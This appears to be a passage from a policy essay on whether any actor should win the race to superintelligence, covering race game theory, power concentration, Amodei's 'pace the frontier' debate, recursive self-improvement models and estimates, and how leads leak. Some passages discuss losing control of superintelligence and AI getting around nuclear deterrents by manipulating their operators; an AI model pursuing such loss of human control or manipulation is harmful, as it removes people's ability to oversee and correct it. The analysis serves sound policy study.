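The usual reply is that refusing to race does not stop an authoritarian government from racing. An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how strong this reply is. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance of China going ahead if it holds back. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares most about its own survival will build, because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance. The example leaves out the risks of war and a coup at home. If those add more than 10 percentage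 points to the risk of building, the United States should hold back. But nobody can estimate the risks that precisely, and a frightened government may well make guesses that favour racing.

Katzke and Futerman want to lower the 20 percent chance of China going ahead. If an agreement with inspections cut it to 5 percent, holding back would be safer than building, even though inspectors might miss something. They believe both governments would keep such an agreement as long as each expected the other to, since neither wants the dangers of a race. They also consider inspection feasible, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or to do it with far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let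 people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement would therefore give governments more time, and its value would depend on how they used that time.

The proposal is narrower than a halt to AI. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because armies and businesses use much the same systems. They think the United States could keep its general lead in technology while giving up the race to superintelligence. A government that took their advice would still have its army and nuclear weapons, so it would be helpless against a cheating rival only if the rival reached superintelligence before anyone noticed.

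Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that learned how to keep superintelligence under control could publish the method without any agreement with its rivals, because no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Publishing the method would also help a Chinese government that wanted a superintelligence it could safely use against others, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that racing would deal with China as neatly as Aschenbrenner hoped. His plan works only if China does nothing while it falls behind, and then either gives in to threats or loses a war whose toll the United States can accept.

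In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose badly if either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, it would make little difference whether China or a rival built AGI first, and each country would have a selfish reason to hold back regardless of what the other did.

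Tegmark therefore wants each country to adopt its own safety standards for AI, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could develop "tool AI" at full speed, his term for controllable systems that help with specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Anyone who wanted to build AGI would first have to show, with numbers, that it was safe enough. Makers of jet engines already have to do this, and their engines fail at a rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. The United States and China could each set such standards without trusting the other, and later press other countries to follow. Tools and general agents have become harder to tell apart since he wrote in 2024, because companies now sell systems that do long, complex jobs from start to finish.

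Tegmark's plan works without trust only if both governments share his pessimism about controlling AI. People who expect the first builder to dominate do not share it, although Amadori and colleagues find that they and people who fear losing control largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance. A commenter on Tegmark's essay saw the main question as whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. Someone who thinks control will almost certainly fail should side with Tegmark. Someone who puts that risk at 5 percent, and expects an endless dictatorship if China wins, still has a reason to race despite his argument, but would also have to worry about war and a coup at home.

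### Power that others can answer

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a single dominant AI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even people who mean to use it well. Power can corrupt people without magic because their decency depends partly on social pressure. Most people have both generous and selfish desires, and the people around them reward the generous ones and punish the selfish ones. People can fake good motives, but others can partly see through this, so becoming decent is often easier than pretending.

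Enough power removes the pressure to behave well, because nobody can punish a ruler they cannot resist. People also stop bringing the ruler bad news. Those willing to behave badly to gain power may also be more likely to get it, and they learn to excuse what they did. Cotton-Barratt thinks the same is true of companies and governments. If so, comparing the candidates' characters is not enough, because part of a candidate's good character comes from living among others of similar power, and the winner would no longer have such peers.

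His second objection is that everyone else would live at the winner's mercy, which is bad even if the winner stays kind, just as being a slave to a benevolent master is still bad. He takes the comparison from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as not being under anyone's domination. By this definition, people would lose their freedom as soon as someone won, even if the winner never mistreated them.

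Cotton-Barratt thinks that several leading projects would be much safer than one. They would compete to sell AI services, which would make their customers more capable and harder to exploit. Customers could then demand evidence that the systems they buy are not secretly loyal to the developer. If one project behaved badly, the others could help punish it. He worries that a few projects might collude. He is also wary of having one organisation train the best model and license it to many companies, because that organisation would still be a single point of control.

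He calls the essay deliberately one-sided. He concedes that a single project may be inevitable, or even the best option, since separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. A reader could accept all his concerns and still back a winner. That reader would want strong checks inside the winning institution, above all to stop any one person from deciding who else holds power.

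Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, hopes that the right technologies will keep power dispersed. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that delaying technology does great harm but that AI calls for unusual care. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes his complaint that both people who want faster AI and people who fear it too often plan to give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best. His alternative is "d/acc", in which "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants to speed up the technologies that protect people. Vaccines and secure software, for example, protect their users without giving them power over anyone else. Buterin compares this to changing the landscape. Islands and mountains are hard to invade, which in his view helps free societies to grow there, while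 open steppe favours whoever conquers first.

In a later essay, *Balance of Power*, Buterin argues that economies of scale now outweigh the forces that used to hold back large governments and companies, according to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. He proposes laws that force technology to spread, along with "adversarial interoperability", which lets newcomers make products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission. Buterin therefore accepts something close to the premise that big leads grow, but he thinks policy can correct this, so he does not conclude that someone must win.

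Defence usually comes late. Countries dealt with smog and acid rain only after living with them for years, and they might not get a second chance after an engineered plague or a superintelligent system. It is also hard to spread only the defensive uses of a technology. A model that finds weaknesses in software, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can help attackers as well as defenders. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends sharing capabilities broadly as a check on anyone who tries to seize power, but warns that wide distribution also has risks.

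*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes a bolder reply by reversing Cotton-Barratt's reasoning. It argues that competing for power corrupts people, while holding it securely "probably purifies" them. On this view, a moderately kind person with nothing left to fear would become kinder, so the safest course may be to concentrate control over superintelligence as much as possible. The essay admits that power and corruption have gone together so far, but explains this by saying that past rulers were never truly secure. That makes the theory hard to test before somebody has absolute power, and if it turned out to be wrong, nobody could take the power back.

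Another problem with dispersal is that a democracy that broke up its leading AI projects would leave those of authoritarian rivals such as China intact. But a country can disperse power at home and still lead abroad. Several American companies compete at the frontier today, and the United States still leads. The two aims conflict only if keeping the lead requires merging those companies into one national project or letting one of them absorb the rest.

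### Who chooses the winner

Even if one candidate would rule better than the others, somebody has to decide which one it is. People who make the argument seldom nominate anyone but their own side. Tegmark has complained of this in the AI safety community, and American officials nominate America. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to discount their judgement, though it does not prove them wrong, since someone who cares about safety may well start a careful company.

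Concentration of power already affects AI research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He wants a research commons, shared by many researchers, with enough money and computing power to compete, though he does not want everything published.

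In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies commit to common rules, and that the United States coordinate with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that all these proposals benefit Anthropic, which was then ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

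Karpf's most concrete criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf thinks evaluators without that backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of them.

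This is a good argument for making inspection compulsory and paying inspectors well from public money, but a weaker one against the rules themselves. Any rule that requires careful practices will favour the company that already follows them, so the benefit to Anthropic is little evidence of whether a rule is good. Karpf also overstates his case when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had already proposed that the US government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model.

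In November 2026 the dispute widened to whether people should keep making such decisions at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported from anonymous sources that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected public remarks by Amodei. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

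Executives at rival companies disagreed. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Both had a commercial interest in the contrast with Anthropic. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that the view is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thinks a handover would be good. If a favoured actor did plan a handover, its supporters would be backing whatever system it later put in charge, and nobody can judge that system's character before it exists.

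Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Mills reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that he ruled out giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

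Amodei's distinction is sensible, and handing a car's steering to AI clearly falls on the permitted side of it. One of the passages Mills cites, from *Machines of Loving Grace*, is harder to place. It imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That is closer to governing than to driving a car, although Amodei offered it only as one possibility and suggested that the systems' judgements could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

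Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, thinks a democratic process should start with whether to build such systems at all. "No one voted for this," he writes, and he is sure that no public would. As an example of consultation so far, he describes how Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's model Claude. The company decided what to do with their answers, and nobody asked them whether it should build the model.

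Lovely is probably right that nobody authorised the companies, but it is less clear that he is right about how people would vote. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, which shows distrust but is weak evidence of how they would vote on superintelligence. American voters also elected a president who wants the country to win in AI. That gives a national race some democratic backing, but it doesn't entitle any company to declare itself the trustworthy actor.

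If Americans voted to stop AI development, the Chinese government could carry on without asking its own citizens. But elected governments could take the choice of leader away from the companies without stopping development. They could set the conditions under which anyone may lead, and send in inspectors whom the companies cannot dismiss. Amodei accepts part of this. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he would prefer oversight by a combination of elected governments, because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He added that this would be "the work of years". As Lovely points out, Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, the companies will have made the choice before any such joint authority exists.

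## Whether a lead in AI compounds until nobody can catch up

An actor with a lead in AI could extend it in three ways. It can earn more money and buy more chips, have its AI systems do the research for the next generation of AI, or use them to run factories that build more factories. Followers can do the same things, so the lead compounds only if being ahead makes an actor grow faster than those behind it.

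### Money, chips, data and staff

Successful AI companies grow much as other businesses do. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which make better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast this is happening. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months.

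These figures describe a whole industry, and the relationship between training compute and capability makes it harder for one company to pull away from the rest. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. On the trend they use, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, whatever the starting level. A company with twice its rival's compute would therefore be about 4.5 points ahead, and its lead would stay the same if both kept doubling their compute. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, are 16 points apart.

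The gap between the leader and its competitors would widen if customers and investors preferred the best model so strongly that the leader's share of the chips kept rising. But AI companies' budgets come mostly from outside investors, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so a trailing company can still raise money to catch up. Data may be a more lasting advantage, because a widely used model generates information that competitors cannot simply buy. An advantage in hiring would probably matter less as AI took over more of the research.

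This kind of growth is also fairly slow, because it depends on power stations, chip factories and the consent of people who live nearby. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If a leader runs out of places to build, its rivals have time to catch up.

### AI that does AI research

Recursive self-improvement could make a lead in software grow much faster, because better software runs on the chips a developer already has. The main obstacle is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

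Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain how these forces compete in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their example, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. The pace stays the same if it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling took.

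A short formula covers all such cases. Let S be the quality of the software, measured by how much research it does on a given number of chips, and let I be all the research effort so far. Let r be the number of times S doubles when I doubles. With suitable units,

S = I^r

If r is 2, for example, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good.

Now suppose that compute is fixed and AI does all the research. The effort added each month is then proportional to S, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research. The total effort I therefore grows at a rate proportional to S divided by I. S grows r times as fast as I, and I equals S^(1/r), so

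growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. The growth rate stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 0.89 times as long for an r of 1.2 and 1.35 times for an r of 0.7.

Suppose a leader's first doubling takes six months, and a follower starts six months later with equal compute and copies nothing. When the follower starts, the leader's software is twice as good. The table compares them after the leader's tenth doubling.

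| r | Time the leader needs for ten doublings | How many times better the leader's software is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 38 months | 6 |
| 1 | 60 months | 2 |
| 0.7 | 321 months | 1.04 |

The follower is six months behind in every row. With an r of 1.2, the same six-month delay leaves the follower's software further and further behind the leader's, and the formula predicts infinitely good software after 55 months. Physical limits would stop progress before then, and the follower would reach the same limits about six months after the leader. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would have to use its advantage before the follower caught up.

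A lead can still be dangerous when r is below 1, because the initial speed of progress also matters. Forethought estimates that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that full automation might cut this to a month or two. Suppose the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. A leader with a six-month head start would have software about 14 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower began. That ratio would fall to about 3.3 after another six months and to less than 2 by the end of the leader's second year. The advantage would be temporary, but it could be large enough for the leader to do lasting damage.

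Unequal compute makes a bigger difference than a head start. If two developers start level with an r of 1, but one has twice as many chips, its software doubles every six months while the other's doubles every twelve. After five years, the first developer's software is 32 times as good. Even with an r of 0.7, the gap settles at about five times. These figures are somewhat too high, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Still, they suggest that a lasting advantage in chips matters whatever the value of r, while a head start compounds only if r is above 1. This supports the case for protecting a lead through export controls on chips.

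### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown. Forethought relied most on a study by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in image recognition. Epoch's central estimates of r for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) made further estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* but warned that their data on both effort and results were very imperfect. The newest estimate is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI.

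| What improved | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI, cited by Tadepalli | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

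Most of the central estimates are above 1, but every range except one extends both above and below 1. With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, the gap in the example above would grow from a factor of 2 to only about 2.8 after ten doublings.

Tadepalli also objects that the simple model treats many copies of a weak researcher as equal to one strong researcher, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it gets from each chip on those tasks). Progress can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If capability improves too slowly, people have to do the remaining tasks, which slows the whole process. If efficiency improves too slowly, a fixed number of chips has to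 cover more and more tasks while each chip does no more work than before.

Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. For capability, the paper uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli finds that capability has probably grown fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Returns above 1 are enough for this, and the paper estimates 3.45 for capability and close to 1 for efficiency.

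Both kinds of progress were fast enough in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are uncertain and come from a period when people did most of the research. The largest uncertainty by far is how quickly efficiency improves. AI companies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing better data.

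### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had millions of automated researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run experiments. Better ideas or cleverly designed small tests could make up for this, but nobody knows how much.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using the past behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu reason that if compute can replace researchers, companies should use much more of it per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. The strength of this response is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1,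 the shortage eventually stops extra researchers from being useful.

Two models of the same data gave opposite answers. The first counted raw compute and estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at 2.58, which would allow a software explosion. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, since larger models need larger tests. That elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

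Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for the compute used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which they admit could badly distort the second result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has since estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

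Forethought argues that better algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them. Whitfill and Wu give a good reply in their second model, where the same algorithms also make the largest AI models more powerful, so a test at the frontier still takes the same share of a company's compute. Running more experiments would therefore help only if results from small models predicted the behavior of large ones increasingly well. Tadepalli's simulations leave out the need for experiments, so their 49 percent figure is too high if experiments are the bottleneck.

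Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose overall efficiency depends on two sets of algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Progress is fast at first, then slows as the other set becomes the bottleneck. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

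A shortage of compute would slow both the leader and its followers, but it would not remove a leader's advantage in chips. If the number of experiments limits progress, the developer with the most chips can run the most. The claim that a compute shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion is therefore weaker as an argument against a lasting lead.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have started to publish better evidence about this loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the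 quantity of code and ignores its quality.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff had reported a gain of 50 percent. People often overestimate this kind of benefit, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat below four. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

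Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The improvement is striking, but it does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast, because the test is unusually well suited to a model, with a fixed goal and attempts that the model can check within minutes.

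In a more open-ended project, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

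AI was less impressive at deciding what to do next, where it was improving but still behind good researchers. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step without knowing what had happened afterwards. A Claude model that knew the outcome judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

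Such gaps matter because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. This problem has already occurred at Anthropic, where engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that would make researchers more than nine times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, or about 9 percent a point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI was not yet raising productivity enough to keep progress accelerating on its own. A twofold gain, at the top of METR's range, would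 be only about 4 percent a point.

Their threshold depends on r, which they take to be 1. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the fourfold gain would just exceed it. The figures also average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the most recent models probably contribute more per point.

There are signs that this has happened. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. In May, Axios reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.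 Outside forecasters had been more cautious about a related question. In August 2025, experts saw a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the chance at 8 percent. Both forecasts came before most of the 2026 evidence.

Faster research helps a leader pull away only if its rivals do not get the same help. Anthropic and OpenAI both report large gains, and Amodei says the loop is starting across the industry. So far this is better evidence that the whole field is accelerating than that one company is pulling away. That would change if a developer kept a much better model to itself for its own research.

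### Machines that build machines

Software improves quickly, but it does not mine ore or build robots by itself. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could dominate through industry alone, without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions speculative.

Today a large economy does not grow faster just because it is large. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. If larger economies grew faster, smaller ones would fall further behind. Suppose each economy's growth rate were proportional to its size, and one economy produced 60 units and another 40. By the time the smaller economy had doubled to 80, the larger would have quadrupled to 240. Most economists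 do not expect AI to accelerate growth much, but Davidson considers it plausible that machines could eventually double an economy's output in weeks.

Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leader to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level if its share rose as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. A group of democracies could therefore outgrow the rest of the world more easily than any one of them could alone.

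No country can make everything it needs, advanced chips included, so a sudden end to trade would hurt everyone, even the leader. Davidson suggests that a leader might cut its ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get terms that preserved its advantage. He thinks economic dominance would easily justify a temporary loss of output if growth were fast enough.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. In his example, American AI systems help German workers build better robots in German factories, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany. The US government would have to block many profitable sales to stop this. It might block sales to China, as it already does with chips, but Americans would be less willing to cut off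 other democracies. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to prevent others from copying its technology.

A country could make an economic lead permanent by claiming resources in space that nobody else uses yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. But a country with 60 percent of the world's output might get only 60 percent of those resources, especially if others saw what was at stake, so space could preserve a large lead without necessarily creating one.

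Davidson thinks it is less likely, but not absurd, that a single company would outgrow the world. If a company had $1 trillion of factories, robots and other equipment and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the $400 trillion everyone else started with. Davidson originally estimated that equipment would double about once a year after AGI arrived, and at that rate the same growth would take nine years. He later decided that a software explosion might make much faster doubling plausible. The company would still need a government that allowed this growth.

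### From better software to power over armed states

Neither better software nor a larger economy is by itself a decisive strategic advantage. An actor with much better AI might design better weapons, but it would also have to build them and teach its armed forces to use them. Senior national security figures interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, often saw this last step as the decisive one. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared an army that could not absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

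Nuclear weapons are the most serious obstacle. A country far behind in everything else can still deter an attack if a few of its warheads would probably get through. Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue that AI might overcome this deterrent, for example by finding the submarines that carry many of the missiles.

Pruet and colleagues show how this could happen. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century of progress at the old pace by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and the last of them would not yet have gone on its first patrol. But detection would already be 50 years ahead of what its designers could have expected it to face by the end of its service life. These submarines deter an attack only while they are hard to find, so the consequences would be serious.

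This example, which is not a forecast, takes ten years. A rival that saw its submarines becoming visible would have time to build more missiles or find other ways to hide them. An AI leader would need to stay ahead throughout or make the change happen much faster. Finding a submarine is also easier than destroying every submarine and mobile launcher at almost the same moment.

A successful first strike would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a country has 400 warheads, and an attacker destroys 95 percent of them before launch and intercepts 90 percent of the rest. Two warheads still arrive, and may destroy two cities. If both rates were 99 percent, the expected number arriving would be 0.04, or roughly a 4 percent chance of losing a city. The attacker would also have to be confident of those rates without ever testing them against the real arsenal. A government might accept such a risk if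 it believed its own survival was at stake, but it would need much more than a lead in software to carry out the strike.

Amodei makes a stronger argument when he suggests that AI could get around the weapons, for example by manipulating their operators. Software could do some of this without new factories. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software during its first weeks of use by selected partners. But disabling a nuclear force is harder than breaking into ordinary computer networks. British submarines carry sealed instructions for their commanders in case the government is destroyed, so an attack that cut off communication from London would not necessarily prevent retaliation.

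A decisive advantage would also have to work against every nuclear power that might resist. If the United States could disarm China but not Russia, it would be extraordinarily strong but still unable to dominate the world. None of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident they could predict how AI would change this. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that some country gains a decisive advantage, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend, but he is fairly uncertain of the figure.

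Davidson's economic route might avoid a nuclear war, since an opponent may never reach a point where it would rather launch its missiles than accept slightly slower growth than the leader's. But Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. A country whose share of the world's output fell to 1 percent would have little influence over the world economy, but invading it would still be extremely dangerous if it kept a working nuclear force.

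## How quickly rivals catch up

If rivals usually reach each new capability within a few months, a leader has to use its advantage almost at once or lose it. Premise 2 is then true only if a few months are enough to win. So far, AI developers have found it hard to keep what they learn to themselves.

### How a lead leaks

AI companies used to learn from their rivals mainly through published research. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. The leading American companies now reveal much less about how they train their best models, but every product launch still shows competitors what can be done. American companies can also learn from China's DeepSeek, which has published detailed accounts of its methods.

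Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and within a few years the two companies were competing at the frontier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that talent still moves between the leading labs and between countries. They take this as a sign that no all-out race is under way, since governments in such a race would try to stop that movement.

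Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify these open-weight models, and competitors can build on them instead of starting from nothing. Such releases limit how far anyone can fall behind, but they do not close the gap to models that the leader keeps private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that the US government debated a ban and decided against it. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories, however, are starting to keep their best models private.

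A follower can also distil a model it cannot download by training its own model on that model's answers to a huge number of questions. This is cheap because the answers contain the results of expensive trial and error. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares them from building their own training data. Distillation probably works best for skills that the leader's model readily shows. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is far behind American models at exploiting software weaknesses.

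A rival that stole the leader's model would close the gap completely, at least briefly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would reliably stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and a few months' work is unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5. The rival would still need enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skill to improve it. Without these, it would fall behind again when the leader built its next model. AI might also help companies defend themselves, but nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

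Rivals can also catch up without any contact with the leader, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost three years earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Amodei estimates that costs fall fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a twenty-fifth of the leader's budget could match one of the leader's models about 28 months later. Chinese developers have been much faster than that, so something else must also be helping them.

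### How far behind the followers are

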